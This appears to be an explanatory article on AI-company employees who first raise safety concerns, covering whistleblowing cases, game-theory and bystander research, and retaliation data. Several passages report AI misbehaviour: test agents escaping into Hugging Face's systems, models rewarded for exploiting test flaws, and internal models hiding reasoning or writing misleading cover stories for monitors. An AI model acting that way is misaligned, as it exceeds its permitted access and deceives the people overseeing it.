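# Flagging AI risks inside companies: the employees who raise concerns first

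## What does it mean to be the first to flag an AI risk?

People who work at a company that builds or uses artificial intelligence (AI) can learn of a danger in a system before customers, regulators or outside researchers can. Some keep it to themselves, while others tell a manager, a safety team, the board, a government agency or a newspaper. Reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to stop it, inside or outside the organisation, is called whistleblowing. The practice is far older than AI, but it became a public issue for the AI industry in June 2024, when, as TechRepublic reported, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter asking for protection when they warn about risks. All three are frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

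A first mover is the first employee known to have raised a particular risk with someone able to act on it, before colleagues did so openly. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) described a "first-mover disadvantage" in accusations of sexual harassment, in which the first accuser cannot tell whether other victims exist or would dare to back the claim. They thought the same problem could arise in corporate whistleblowing.

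The definition includes the word "known" because somebody may have raised the same concern earlier, to no effect, and left no trace. The risk also has to be specific enough for a manager to check, such as a particular image generator producing violent pictures, rather than a general belief that AI will end badly. Finally, a first mover has to raise the problem, not just notice it. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of an OpenAI test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission weeks before, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The first mover would be whoever first took that observation to a person with the power to halt the tests, if anyone did.

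### Testers, joiners, leakers and resigners

Companies employ red teamers to attack a model and find out where it fails, and *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues for auditors who would give the board independent information about risk. People in these roles are expected to report problems, and few colleagues will see their reports as disloyal. But they can become first movers if a manager shelves a finding and they take it to more senior staff anyway.

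Colleagues who join later are in a different position from the first person to raise a concern. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for US government action. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. A junior researcher who signs alongside leaders like these takes some risk, though probably much less than one who says the same thing alone to a manager who does not want to hear it.

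A leaker passes non-public information to an outsider, typically a journalist, and usually stays anonymous. The journalist can publish the information but cannot switch off a model, and the leaker may never have told anyone who could. Leaks now supply much of what the public knows about AI risks inside companies. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

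Some employees resign and warn the public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in 2026, two months before his equity would have vested. His post announcing it had more than 115 million views when Axios published *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left and published an essay in *The Atlantic*, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Such warnings tend to be broad. Coxon warned that the technology could end humanity, which is much harder to check than a fault report that a colleague could confirm or refute within a week.

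One person can take on several of these roles in turn. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, told its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety", according to NZ Herald. He spoke publicly only after he had left.

### What insiders can see

In the 2024 letter, the signers wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), a former OpenAI engineer's evidence to the US Senate, reproduces the letter's text.

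Employees sometimes have information about models that hardly anyone outside the company has used. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff relied heavily on an unreleased system, "Model 2", for coding and generating data, and that it had no plans to release it (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Employees are almost the only people who can notice problems with a model like that. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

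Training records show how a model came to behave as it does. When OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face breach, it found that some models had received positive rewards after exploiting flaws in their test environment, which can make them more likely to do it again. An outsider could have seen, at most, the resulting behaviour. Incident logs also contain information that outsiders usually can't see. Axios reported that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. Test results and launch schedules matter most together, because an employee who knows both can tell when a release date leaves too little time to run the tests or fix the problems they reveal.

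An engineer close to a system may still see one alarming log without knowing about the fix that another team is building. But lack of authority seems to be a bigger obstacle than lack of knowledge. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes a study in which Alessia Vlasceanu interviewed engineers in technology, finance, chipmaking and research organisations. They readily named inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions in the systems they built, but they lacked the authority to do anything about them. Interviews cannot show how common this is, and the researchers plan a larger survey.

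### Why an AI concern is harder to raise than fraud

Unlike a bookkeeper who finds a forged invoice, an employee with an AI concern often has no law that forbids the problem, no harm that has already happened, no document that proves it, and no assurance that other experts would agree.

Often no law covers the risk an employee flags. Ordinary whistleblower protection centres on illegal activity, a limitation the 2024 letter criticised. In Lawfare's *A Right to Warn*, the legal researcher Charlie Bullock discussed a US bill that would cover "substantial and specific dangers" to public safety even where nobody has broken a specific law. California's SB 53 covers some lawful dangers, but according to Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try*, it protects safety disclosures only when the danger involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion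 in damage.

The first employee to flag an AI risk is usually predicting a harm that has not happened yet. Even if the employee is right, they may look like an alarmist when no harm follows, whether the company fixed the fault or just got lucky.

Experts also disagree. Some of the insiders Mills spoke to believed that researchers could solve the problem of controlling the most advanced models, while others thought companies should stop training new ones. A manager who would rather not act can therefore find a well-qualified colleague who sees no need to. The evidence that might settle the matter is in internal logs and test results. Employees have usually signed a confidentiality agreement, so they cannot easily show this evidence to an outside specialist and ask whether they have misread it.

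In *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, Miceli and Near (1985) used questionnaires from nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations. They found that employees who had observed apparent wrongdoing were more likely to report it if the evidence was convincing and the wrong was serious. Fraud often meets both conditions, but with an AI risk the feared outcome may be enormous while the evidence for it is only a handful of odd test runs.

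Some AI concerns, like reports of fraud, are about something plainly illegal. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, summarises an anonymous account in which the safety team at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, warned internally about child sexual abuse material and no action followed. AIWI did not ask xAI to corroborate this, so it remains an allegation.

### The kinds of concern

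Harmful product features are the easiest AI risks to explain to a stranger. In 2024, Microsoft employee Shane Jones reported that the company's image generator produced violent and harmful content. According to AIWI, Microsoft changed the product, and Jones still works there.

Weak security is harder to see from outside, because the product may still work well. Saunders testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. OpenAI has said publicly that it takes security seriously.

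A concern about rushed testing can be sound even if the model turns out to be harmless, because the concern is about the process. People close to OpenAI complained in 2024 that the company had rushed its safety tests of the model GPT-4o, according to Futurism's *We basically failed at the process*.

Other employees object that a company has broken a commitment about how it would handle its models. Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft tested a new model without the approval of a safety board. A Microsoft spokesperson disputed this at the time, saying the tests had not used any OpenAI model, NZ Herald reported.

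The most contested kind of AI risk is loss of control, in which a model evades the people supervising it or may soon be able to. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for their human monitors.

Employees can also be the first to flag a risk at companies that only use AI. A loan officer might notice that a purchased scoring tool turns down applicants from one district for no visible reason. The officer can see the tool's outputs but not its training records, and the employer may depend on the supplier to fix it. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports on a UK survey of 2,400 executives and employees by Writer, in which 28% of employees had seen AI tools produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. Three in ten did not feel safe reporting such things internally,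 yet 90% of executives believed staff were comfortable doing so. Writer sells AI software to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and the 28% figure combines very different faults.

### From a manager to the public

A concern can travel a long way. Roughly in order, the possible steps are these:

1. The employee mentions the problem to the line manager, perhaps in a meeting or a chat message.
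2. The employee writes to a more senior manager or to the head of a safety team.
3. The employee files a formal report with the compliance office, a reporting line or internal audit.
4. The employee approaches the board of directors, which can overrule management.
5. The employee goes to a regulator, a legislator or another public body.
6. The employee tells a journalist or addresses the public directly.

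Steps one to four are internal escalation, which means taking a concern to increasingly senior or independent people inside the company. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* uses a coarser scale with three recipients: the employer, a government body and the public.

Few people follow the reporting ladder exactly. Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, examined 868 cases from a British advice line and treated whistleblowing as a long process, whereas earlier research had mostly studied a single decision to speak or stay silent. Figures in Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, show whistleblowers turning to higher management and then to outsiders. At the first attempt, 52% told their line manager and 22% went to higher management. At the second, 14% tried their line manager and 33% higher management. By the third, 35% had turned to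 someone outside. These whistleblowers worked in all sorts of jobs, and nobody has comparable figures for AI companies.

### What the record leaves out

Public cases are the richest evidence on AI. AIWI found more than 70 at AI and technology companies and had published 22 by March 2026, six named and 16 anonymous. It relied on public information and did not contact the companies. Lawsuits add detail under a formal procedure, but a complaint gives only one side's version. For instance, a former xAI engineer alleges that the company fired him for raising safety concerns about its chatbot Grok, according to iTech Post's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Allegedly Being Fired* (2026).

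Surveys could reach the people who never went public, but so far they are weak. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported that 82% of AI workers questioned by Movchan Agency had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. The question covered capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the figure doesn't measure silence about safety alone. AIWI has been running a survey of frontier-company staff, developed with Coventry University, and has promised a report. Company policies show what an employer has promised but little about what happens in practice. One developer's safety framework lets any employee raise concerns about violations, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked it down because it guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation.

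Concerns that companies resolve internally are almost entirely missing from the public record. An engineer might tell a manager that a safeguard fails, and the manager might delay the launch until the team repairs it, without any reporter or court hearing of it. The company has little reason to publicise the episode, since that would mean admitting the fault. Protect, the British charity behind *Whistleblower stories*, hears from around 3,000 whistleblowers a year, from all kinds of workplace, and very few of them can ever become known to the public. Many firms in other industries publish statistics on how reports turned out, and *Call on AI Companies* contrasts this with the secrecy of AI developers.

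Even accounts of well-known cases can omit the concerns raised internally. AIWI lists Kokotajlo's case under external channels only, although he had taken his worry to Altman while he still worked at OpenAI. It also reports that all six of its named cases had some impact on the company, but a case with no impact might never have come to its notice. People who gave up after one conversation are missing from the record too, as are those who never spoke. Because the record lacks both successes and failures, nobody can say whether it makes speaking up look more effective than it is or less.

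## Why is it harder to speak first than second?

If ten engineers see the same alarming test result, each can hope that another will report it. All ten may want the problem fixed and still say nothing. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this kind of situation as a game and shows how sensible individual choices can lead to silence.

### The volunteer's dilemma

In the game, n people each gain b if at least one of them speaks, and nothing if nobody does. Anyone who speaks loses c, which is smaller than b. The players choose at the same time and cannot consult each other. An engineer should speak if they expect everyone else to stay silent, but not if they expect a colleague to speak.

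The group would do well if one particular person spoke and the rest relied on that person to do so. But Diekmann (1993) noted that groups usually cannot settle on who that is without some way to coordinate. If the members are all alike and cannot coordinate, game theorists look for a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which everyone speaks with the same probability and nobody could do better by changing only their own.

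Let q be the probability that any one person stays silent. Speaking yields b − c for certain. Staying silent yields b unless all the other n − 1 people are silent too, so it is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. A person will leave the choice to chance only if the two options are worth the same, which requires q^(n−1) = c/b. Each person therefore speaks with probability 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and nobody speaks with probability (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

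If speaking costs half as much as the benefit it brings, so that c/b = 0.5, the formulas give these results:

| People who know | Chance that each one speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 15.9% | 42.0% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 46.3% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 49.7% |

Adding witnesses makes silence more likely, even though any one of them could end it. Most of the increase comes from the first few extra people. Reducing the harm to the speaker makes silence much less likely. With ten people, cutting that harm from half the benefit of speaking up to one tenth lowers the chance of silence from 46% to about 8%.

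Laboratory tests have supported only part of this theory. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experimenters find individuals volunteer less often in larger groups, but typically do not find that larger groups are more likely to end up with no volunteer at all. So the game seems to be a better guide to how group size affects one engineer's willingness to speak up than to whether everyone will stay silent.

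Employees can also wait to see whether a colleague speaks first. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) studies players who can see whether anyone has volunteered yet and must decide how long to wait for someone else to do it. Before a product launch, waiting can be as harmful as silence, because a warning the day after release may come too late to change anything.

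The game explains why people wait for a volunteer, but nobody in it has a reason to speak second. One report secures the whole benefit, so a second speaker would incur c without adding anything. In a company, though, a manager may dismiss a concern from one engineer but listen when three raise it.

### How one missing person can stop a group

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) modelled choices whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many other people have already made them. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but he also applied the idea to strikes, where he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

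Ayres and Unkovic gave two reasons why a second accuser has an easier time than the first. An accused person can dismiss one complainant as a liar or a crank, but finds it harder to dismiss several. A complainant may also doubt whether the conduct was really wrong, and that doubt lessens when somebody else objects to the same thing. In an AI company, this doubt may matter more than the risk of being dismissed. An engineer who is alone in finding a log alarming has to wonder whether they have misread it. If a colleague independently worries about it too, that is evidence about the model as well as protection against the manager.

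Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins, because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as law-abiding citizens watching a troublemaker.

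Macy and Evtushenko (2020) state the general rule in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. A cascade reaches everyone only if it never runs out of people who are ready to join. When L people are active, more than L members of the group must have a threshold of L or lower. In their extreme case, every member has a threshold of 1. All of them would follow a single colleague, but nobody acts first because nobody has a threshold of 0. A safety team could be in this state even if every member were badly worried.

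Thresholds also depend on what people can see. When an employee raises a concern privately with a manager, confidentiality protects the employee but also hides what they did from colleagues who might have followed.

Macy and Evtushenko then added some randomness to the model, so that people sometimes acted before reaching their threshold and sometimes held back after reaching it. A little randomness could start a cascade in a group with no natural instigator, and the effects were stronger in larger groups. If real companies behave anything like the simulation, a staff of thousands will occasionally produce a first mover nobody could have predicted, while a team of six is much less likely to.

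Granovetter's stalled crowd could also have restarted itself if its two people with threshold 2 had found each other and agreed to step forward together. Each would then have seen two others acting, the window-breaker and the other member of the pair, and the rest of the crowd would have followed in turn.

### Why a silent team looks content

The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a preference one does not privately hold. People do it to avoid trouble, and others see only the public preference. Kuran used the idea to explain why the Iranian revolution and the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe surprised almost everybody. Many people had disliked those regimes for years, but they saw mostly obedient neighbours.

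Suppose eight people attend a launch review and six of them privately think the testing was too short. Each of the six sees seven calm colleagues, assumes they know something reassuring, and approves the launch. The manager records a unanimous decision. That record gives people another reason to keep quiet at the next review, because anyone who objects will have to explain why they agreed last time.

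An executive who hears no complaints may then believe in good faith there are none, which could help explain the gap between executives and staff in the Writer survey. But a team may also be quiet because its members think the model is fine. An executive cannot tell the two cases apart from a meeting, but might be able to with an anonymous poll taken before the discussion.

If hidden doubt is common, the first open objection has value beyond the facts in it, because it shows the other five doubters in the example that they are not alone. That may be all some of them were waiting for. Hidden doubt also makes speaking first harder than it needs to be, because the first person has to decide while everyone else still seems to agree, and may badly underestimate the support they would get.

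### Smoke, a seizure and the wrong line

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested how people behave when those around them do nothing. They asked male students to fill in questionnaires in a small room, then let smoke in through a wall vent. They stopped the experiment when somebody reported the smoke, or after six minutes. Of the 24 students who were alone, 18 (75%) reported it. When two other people in the room were actors who ignored the smoke, only one student in ten did. When all three people were real participants, somebody reported the smoke in only three of eight groups. If each member of those groups had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, about 98% of groups would have reported it.

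Students who had not reported the smoke said afterwards that they had taken it for something harmless, such as steam or air-conditioning vapour, though two thought it was a truth gas. This is probably the closest parallel in the classic experiments to an engineer seeing an odd training log, because the engineer can nearly always explain the log away as a bug in the test.

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) describes an experiment in which each participant sat alone and heard, over an intercom, what seemed to be a fellow student having an epileptic seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who thought they were the only listener had gone for help, compared with 62% of those who believed one other student was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels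 less obliged to act when others could.

But a victim with more listeners would not necessarily be worse off. If five people each had a 31% chance of helping, independently of one another, at least one would help about 84% of the time, almost the same as the rate for a single listener. In the smoke-filled room, where participants could see each other sitting calmly, groups were far less likely to report the smoke than individuals were. The samples were small, but the contrast suggests that seeing colleagues fail to react discourages people more than just knowing they are there. If so, a worrying result may be more likely to be raised when ten engineers read it separately in their inboxes than when they see it together on a screen and notice that nobody else is reacting.

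In the 1950s, Solomon Asch studied the pressure to agree aloud with a group. A student sat in a group of about eight and said which of three lines matched a fourth in length. People judging alone got this wrong less than 1% of the time. Everyone else in the group was working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The students went along with them in about 37% of those rounds, although about a quarter of the students never did.

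Asch then had one of his actors give the correct answer. With that ally, participants made about a quarter as many errors. An actor who disagreed with the majority by choosing an even worse line also helped, reducing errors to 9%. The break in unanimity apparently mattered more than support for the participant's own view. An employee who speaks first but misdiagnoses a fault may therefore still make it easier for a better-informed colleague to speak.

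The ally's effect is a fair measure of how much easier it is to speak second. The difference may be larger in a company. Asch's participants risked a moment's embarrassment in front of strangers, but an employee who disagrees with a launch has to keep working with the same people, and the evidence is rarely as clear as the length of a line.

### Bystanders in real danger

Later research on bystanders is more encouraging. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011), a meta-analysis of decades of studies, compared dangerous emergencies with harmless ones. According to *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, it found that the usual effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, where people may even be more likely to step in if others are present. Other bystanders can help to restrain an attacker, and an attack is much harder than a wisp of smoke to mistake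 for something innocent.

Field studies show the same pattern. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined security-camera footage of public conflicts in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander helped in nine incidents out of ten, and usually three or four did, according to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019). The footage included incidents the police never learned about, which matters because police files tend to miss fights that bystanders ended, much as the public record on AI misses faults that companies repaired quietly.

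The nine-in-ten figure describes whole groups, though. Each person on a crowded street could still be less likely to act than they would have been alone, which is roughly what experimenters found with the volunteer's dilemma. Findings also differ on the role of danger. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review of the camera studies, reports that the likelihood of intervention was unrelated to how dangerous the incident was. Perhaps intervention depends instead on everyone present being able to see what is happening.

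The same review reports that people who intervene run little risk of becoming victims themselves, and that bystanders calm a conflict more successfully when there are more of them and they coordinate. The first finding applies poorly to companies, because an employee, unlike a passer-by who breaks up a fight, depends on the other party for a salary and a reference, and employers sometimes retaliate against people who report problems. The evidence from street conflicts is more encouraging for blatant hazards, such as an AI agent caught attacking another firm's servers, than for a slow drift in test scores that only three people understand.

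### Which assumptions fit an AI team?

The volunteer's dilemma fits a launch review fairly well. Several people have seen the same results, any of them could object, and the one who objects bears most of the unpleasantness. It fits less well when a specialist is the only person who has seen the problem. A specialist who knows this can't leave the objection to a colleague, and in Diekmann's game a single player always speaks because they gain more than they lose by speaking.

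However, the specialist may not know that nobody else has noticed. Darley and Latané's participants were reacting to listeners who did not exist, and an engineer can similarly assume that others have looked at the same dashboard. Diffusion of responsibility depends more on how many people the engineer thinks have noticed than on how many actually have. A manager could remove some of the problem by telling a specific person that nobody else is checking a given result. Assigning the duty in advance also provides the coordination that the players in the game lack, but it does not help with the specialist's other difficulty, that nobody can confirm the finding.

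A more doubtful assumption is that every player gains more from a warning than they lose by giving it. If an AI system would have harmed strangers, most of the benefit of stopping it goes to those strangers, while the employee may lose a bonus or see their shares fall when the launch is delayed. Some employees care enough about the strangers that speaking is still worthwhile to them. The others would lose more than they gain, so they can be expected to stay silent however many people know about the risk.

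Being first can also bring credit. A researcher who finds a serious flaw in time may earn colleagues' respect, and in the model this reward reduces c. If the reward outweighs the drawbacks of speaking first, people should race to report. US law deliberately creates such a race for some frauds. Ayres and Unkovic explain that the False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the proceeds, but only if they are the first to bring the claim. Even so, they thought potential claimants might hold back for fear that they had too little proof to win alone and that the defendant would countersue.

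Employees who are first to raise an AI concern are less certain to get credit than those who are first to report fraud, because it is hard to prove a harm that never happened. Credit seems most likely when colleagues can reproduce the fault on their own machines within a day or so.

Finally, colleagues can talk to each other, unlike the players in the basic game and the students at the intercom. Diekmann found that the game has a definite answer to what a rational person should do only when players can communicate freely. Two engineers can agree over lunch that one will write the report and the other will confirm it. This works only if each is willing to reveal a doubt to the other. One of them still has to speak first, but sounding out a trusted colleague is much less risky than confronting a manager.

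### Holding a report until a second one arrives

Ayres and Unkovic proposed an information escrow for people who would support an accusation but are afraid to make the first one. Each person gives a report to a trusted intermediary, who keeps it sealed and passes it to the authorities only if a set number of other reports name the same wrongdoer. If two reports are required, the intermediary holds the first until a second arrives, then sends both. In Granovetter's stalled crowd, this would let the two hesitant members act together, as an agreement between them would have, even if they didn't know each other.

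The escrow makes it easier to report first in several ways. Depositors know they will not face the accused alone. They also do not know whether they are first, since an earlier report may already be waiting. Because no depositor has seen another's account, investigators have less reason to suspect copying when the details agree. Each account is also written soon after the event, even if it stays sealed for years.

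Ayres and Unkovic simulated how an escrow for complaints might work for professors who harass up to four students each. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain without an escrow, and that the escrow would attract 15% of the victims who would otherwise say nothing and 5% of those who would otherwise complain directly. The average chance that a harassing professor would face an investigation rose from 27.3% to 31.2%. For professors with four victims it rose from 34.4% to 40.7%, but for those with one victim it fell from 10% to 9.5%, because a few complaints that would have gone straight to the university were never released from the escrow.

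Nearly 75% of the escrowed complaints in the simulation were never matched. When the escrow needed three matching complaints to trigger, the share rose to 97%. When Ayres and Unkovic assumed that 70% of victims would complain directly, the escrow slightly reduced the number of investigations. The simulation's inputs were guesses they gathered by informally asking professors and students, so the direction of the results is more informative than the exact figures. An escrow helps most where few people would otherwise speak and where the same wrongdoer has harmed several of them.

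Callisto, an American nonprofit, put the idea into practice for sexual assault on university campuses from 2015. Students could write a private, time-stamped record, send it to their university, or enter it into a matching system so that the university would contact them only if another student named the same perpetrator. According to Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report*, students entered 30.1% of completed records into the matching system that year and sent 13.7% to their university. The system matched 15% of that year's entries and 10% of all entries since the launch. The following year, the New York Health Foundation counted 280 new records, of which students submitted 87 for matching. In a two-year pilot of a later version, Callisto again found matches for 15% of entries, some between students on opposite coasts.

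Many students chose the conditional option when they had it, and some were matched with another victim of the same person. But between 85% and 90% of entries had no match, even though Callisto believes that repeat offenders commit 90% of campus assaults. A match requires two victims of the same person to use the same system, and only 9.1% of undergraduates with access had ever visited the site. Callisto also reported that survivors who visited were six times as likely to report an assault as those who did not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people already thinking of reporting would be the most likely to visit.

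Ayres and Unkovic also suggested escrows for corporate whistleblowing, where workers fear being labelled troublemakers or passed over for promotion. An AI company would first need a way to match reports. Two students can name the same attacker, but two engineers may describe the same fault differently, one as a model that conceals its reasoning and the other as a monitor that has stopped raising alerts. The intermediary would need access to confidential material and enough technical knowledge to see the connection. In a team of four, releasing a matched pair of reports might also reveal who wrote them.

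An escrow works badly for urgent warnings. If a company plans to release a model on Friday, a report that isn't matched until the following month comes too late, and its author may have done nothing else because they felt they had already acted. An escrow works even worse when only one specialist understands a fault, because their report can never find a match, like the single victim's complaint in the simulation. Ayres and Unkovic wanted depositors to keep the right to complain directly at any time. The operators of an escrow for AI risks could add a deadline by asking each depositor, some days before a launch, whether to send the report alone. An engineer who says yes would have a dated record of what they saw, but would still be going first.

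## What happens to early reporters in other industries?

The best data on employees who expose wrongdoing come from corporate fraud, which leaves behind lawsuits, settlements and news coverage. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) covers 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers read about 800 news articles on each case to identify who had exposed it. Management or the board revealed 64 of the frauds. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, 7%.

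Dyck and colleagues credited only whoever started the public scandal. They did not count Sherron Watkins, whom the press called Enron's whistleblower, because an article in the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* had come first. An employee who warned a manager without result would not appear in their data.

### The employees who exposed fraud

The employee's name became public in 17 cases. In 14 of them (82%), the employee said the company had fired them, pushed them out or substantially changed their job. The lawyer for James Bingham, an assistant treasurer at Xerox, said Bingham would "never get a job in Corporate America again". George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, made the cover of *Time* and reached a settlement, but said he would not do it again.

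In ten more cases the employee remained unnamed. Dyck and colleagues took this as a sign that people expected to suffer if identified, though a few of the ten were groups, including a union.

The study behind the 82% figure had no comparison group of employees who kept quiet, so the figure can't be read as the effect of speaking up, though it often is. Companies caught in a fraud often cut staff anyway. One of the 14, a vice-president at HealthSouth, received a 27-month sentence, so staying silent would hardly have saved his job. Nearly a third of the named employees sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether these people lost their jobs for speaking or spoke because they had lost their jobs. But the average harm could also be greater than these cases suggest, because employees who expected the worst treatment probably never came forward.

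Half of the 16 auditing firms that exposed a client's fraud lost that client at about the same time, compared with 15% of auditors when an employee or another outsider exposed the fraud. Sixteen is a small number, and some of those relationships may already have been going badly, but the comparison makes this better evidence of a penalty than the 82% figure.

Three suits in the sample paid employees $35 million, $35 million and $70 million under the False Claims Act, which rewards people who expose fraud against the government. In healthcare, where these claims are most often possible, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for regulation and for how hierarchical each industry was, but it is based on only seven healthcare cases.

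### How common is retaliation?

Surveys reach people whose cases never made the news. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) covered 75,495 employees in 42 countries. In the median country, 72% of those who had seen misconduct in the past year reported it, and 46% of those who reported it said they had suffered retaliation. The Institute of Business Ethics' *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* (2024) describes a survey of 12,000 employees in 16 countries. In that survey, 64% of witnesses to misconduct had raised a concern, and 46% of those who did reported retaliation or some personal disadvantage.

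That agreement may be partly luck, because reported retaliation rates vary between surveys and over time. In the 2024 survey of 753 British employees, only 29% of those who spoke up reported retaliation, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Employees ‘fear retaliation’ as workplace bullying and sexual harassment goes unreported*. The US rate in the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* rose from 22% in 2013 to 44% about four years later. It seems more likely that employees changed what they counted as retaliation, or researchers changed how they measured it, than that employers became twice as likely to retaliate.

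Estimates of how many witnesses report misconduct vary just as widely. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), based on 1.2 million responses from 98 companies, puts the share at half. Wetherell and Pendell's *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior* puts it at 40%, based on Gallup's data.

All the retaliation figures are based on what employees perceived, without the employer's side, and being ignored by a manager can count as much as being dismissed. None of the published results separates the first person to report a problem from colleagues who backed them up, so the retaliation rate for first reporters is unknown. In the 2024 survey, employees under 35 were more likely than those over 55 to raise a concern (70% against 54%) and to report retaliation afterwards (52% against 33%). That could be an effect of rank, since younger employees tend to hold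 junior jobs.

Most employees who report to a regulator seem to have raised their concerns inside the company first. In its annual reports from the late 2010s, the SEC said that more than 80% of the insiders who had won its whistleblower awards had raised the matter internally or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew. But award winners are unusual because their information led to a successful case. They also had a reason to mention any internal report, because the SEC can increase an award for it. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) omits the figure. That year the agency received about 27,000 tips, some 12,000 of them from two people, and gave awards to 48 individuals.

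Internal reports can prompt a company to act, even when the case later reaches a regulator. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) describes an employee who kept reporting internally until the employer investigated and turned itself in. The employee received more than $37 million.

### The fear of becoming a troublemaker

Employees interviewed for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) cited fear of punishment less often than three other reasons for keeping quiet. The study covered 40 full-time employees who were studying part-time for a business degree, 34 of whom had at some point kept quiet about a problem they considered important. When asked why, 30% mentioned a fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer, 27.5% feared damaging a relationship, 25% thought speaking up would change nothing, and 22.5% feared punishment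 such as losing a job or promotion. Twenty-six of the 34 believed that colleagues knew about the problem and felt just as uncomfortable raising it.

Milliken and colleagues used these interviews to explain how a label could do lasting damage. Colleagues trust a "troublemaker" less and leave them out of discussions. The person then gets less information and help, so their work suffers, which seems to confirm the label. By the time a manager acts, the performance problem may be real, which makes it very hard to establish afterwards whether the employee lost their job for raising the concern. The researchers called this part of their account speculative. Their sample was small and came entirely from one university, so the percentages are weak evidence about employees in general.

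Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, looked for traits that set reporters apart by combining 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people said they would report than to whether they actually had. Gallup's figures also show that intention and action can differ widely. In 2020, nine in ten employees told Gallup they would report unethical behaviour. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, criticised researchers for worrying about this gap for decades while doing little to test it. A company that asks staff whether they would speak up in a hypothetical case should therefore discount the answers heavily.

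Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran also found that the workplace might be the best predictor of retaliation. This suggests that employees can judge their risk better by how their company treated the last person who complained than by how well they can present their own case. The evidence is correlational, though. A hostile workplace may cause retaliation, or people who suffered retaliation may describe their workplace as more hostile.

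### Do companies with more reports face fewer lawsuits?

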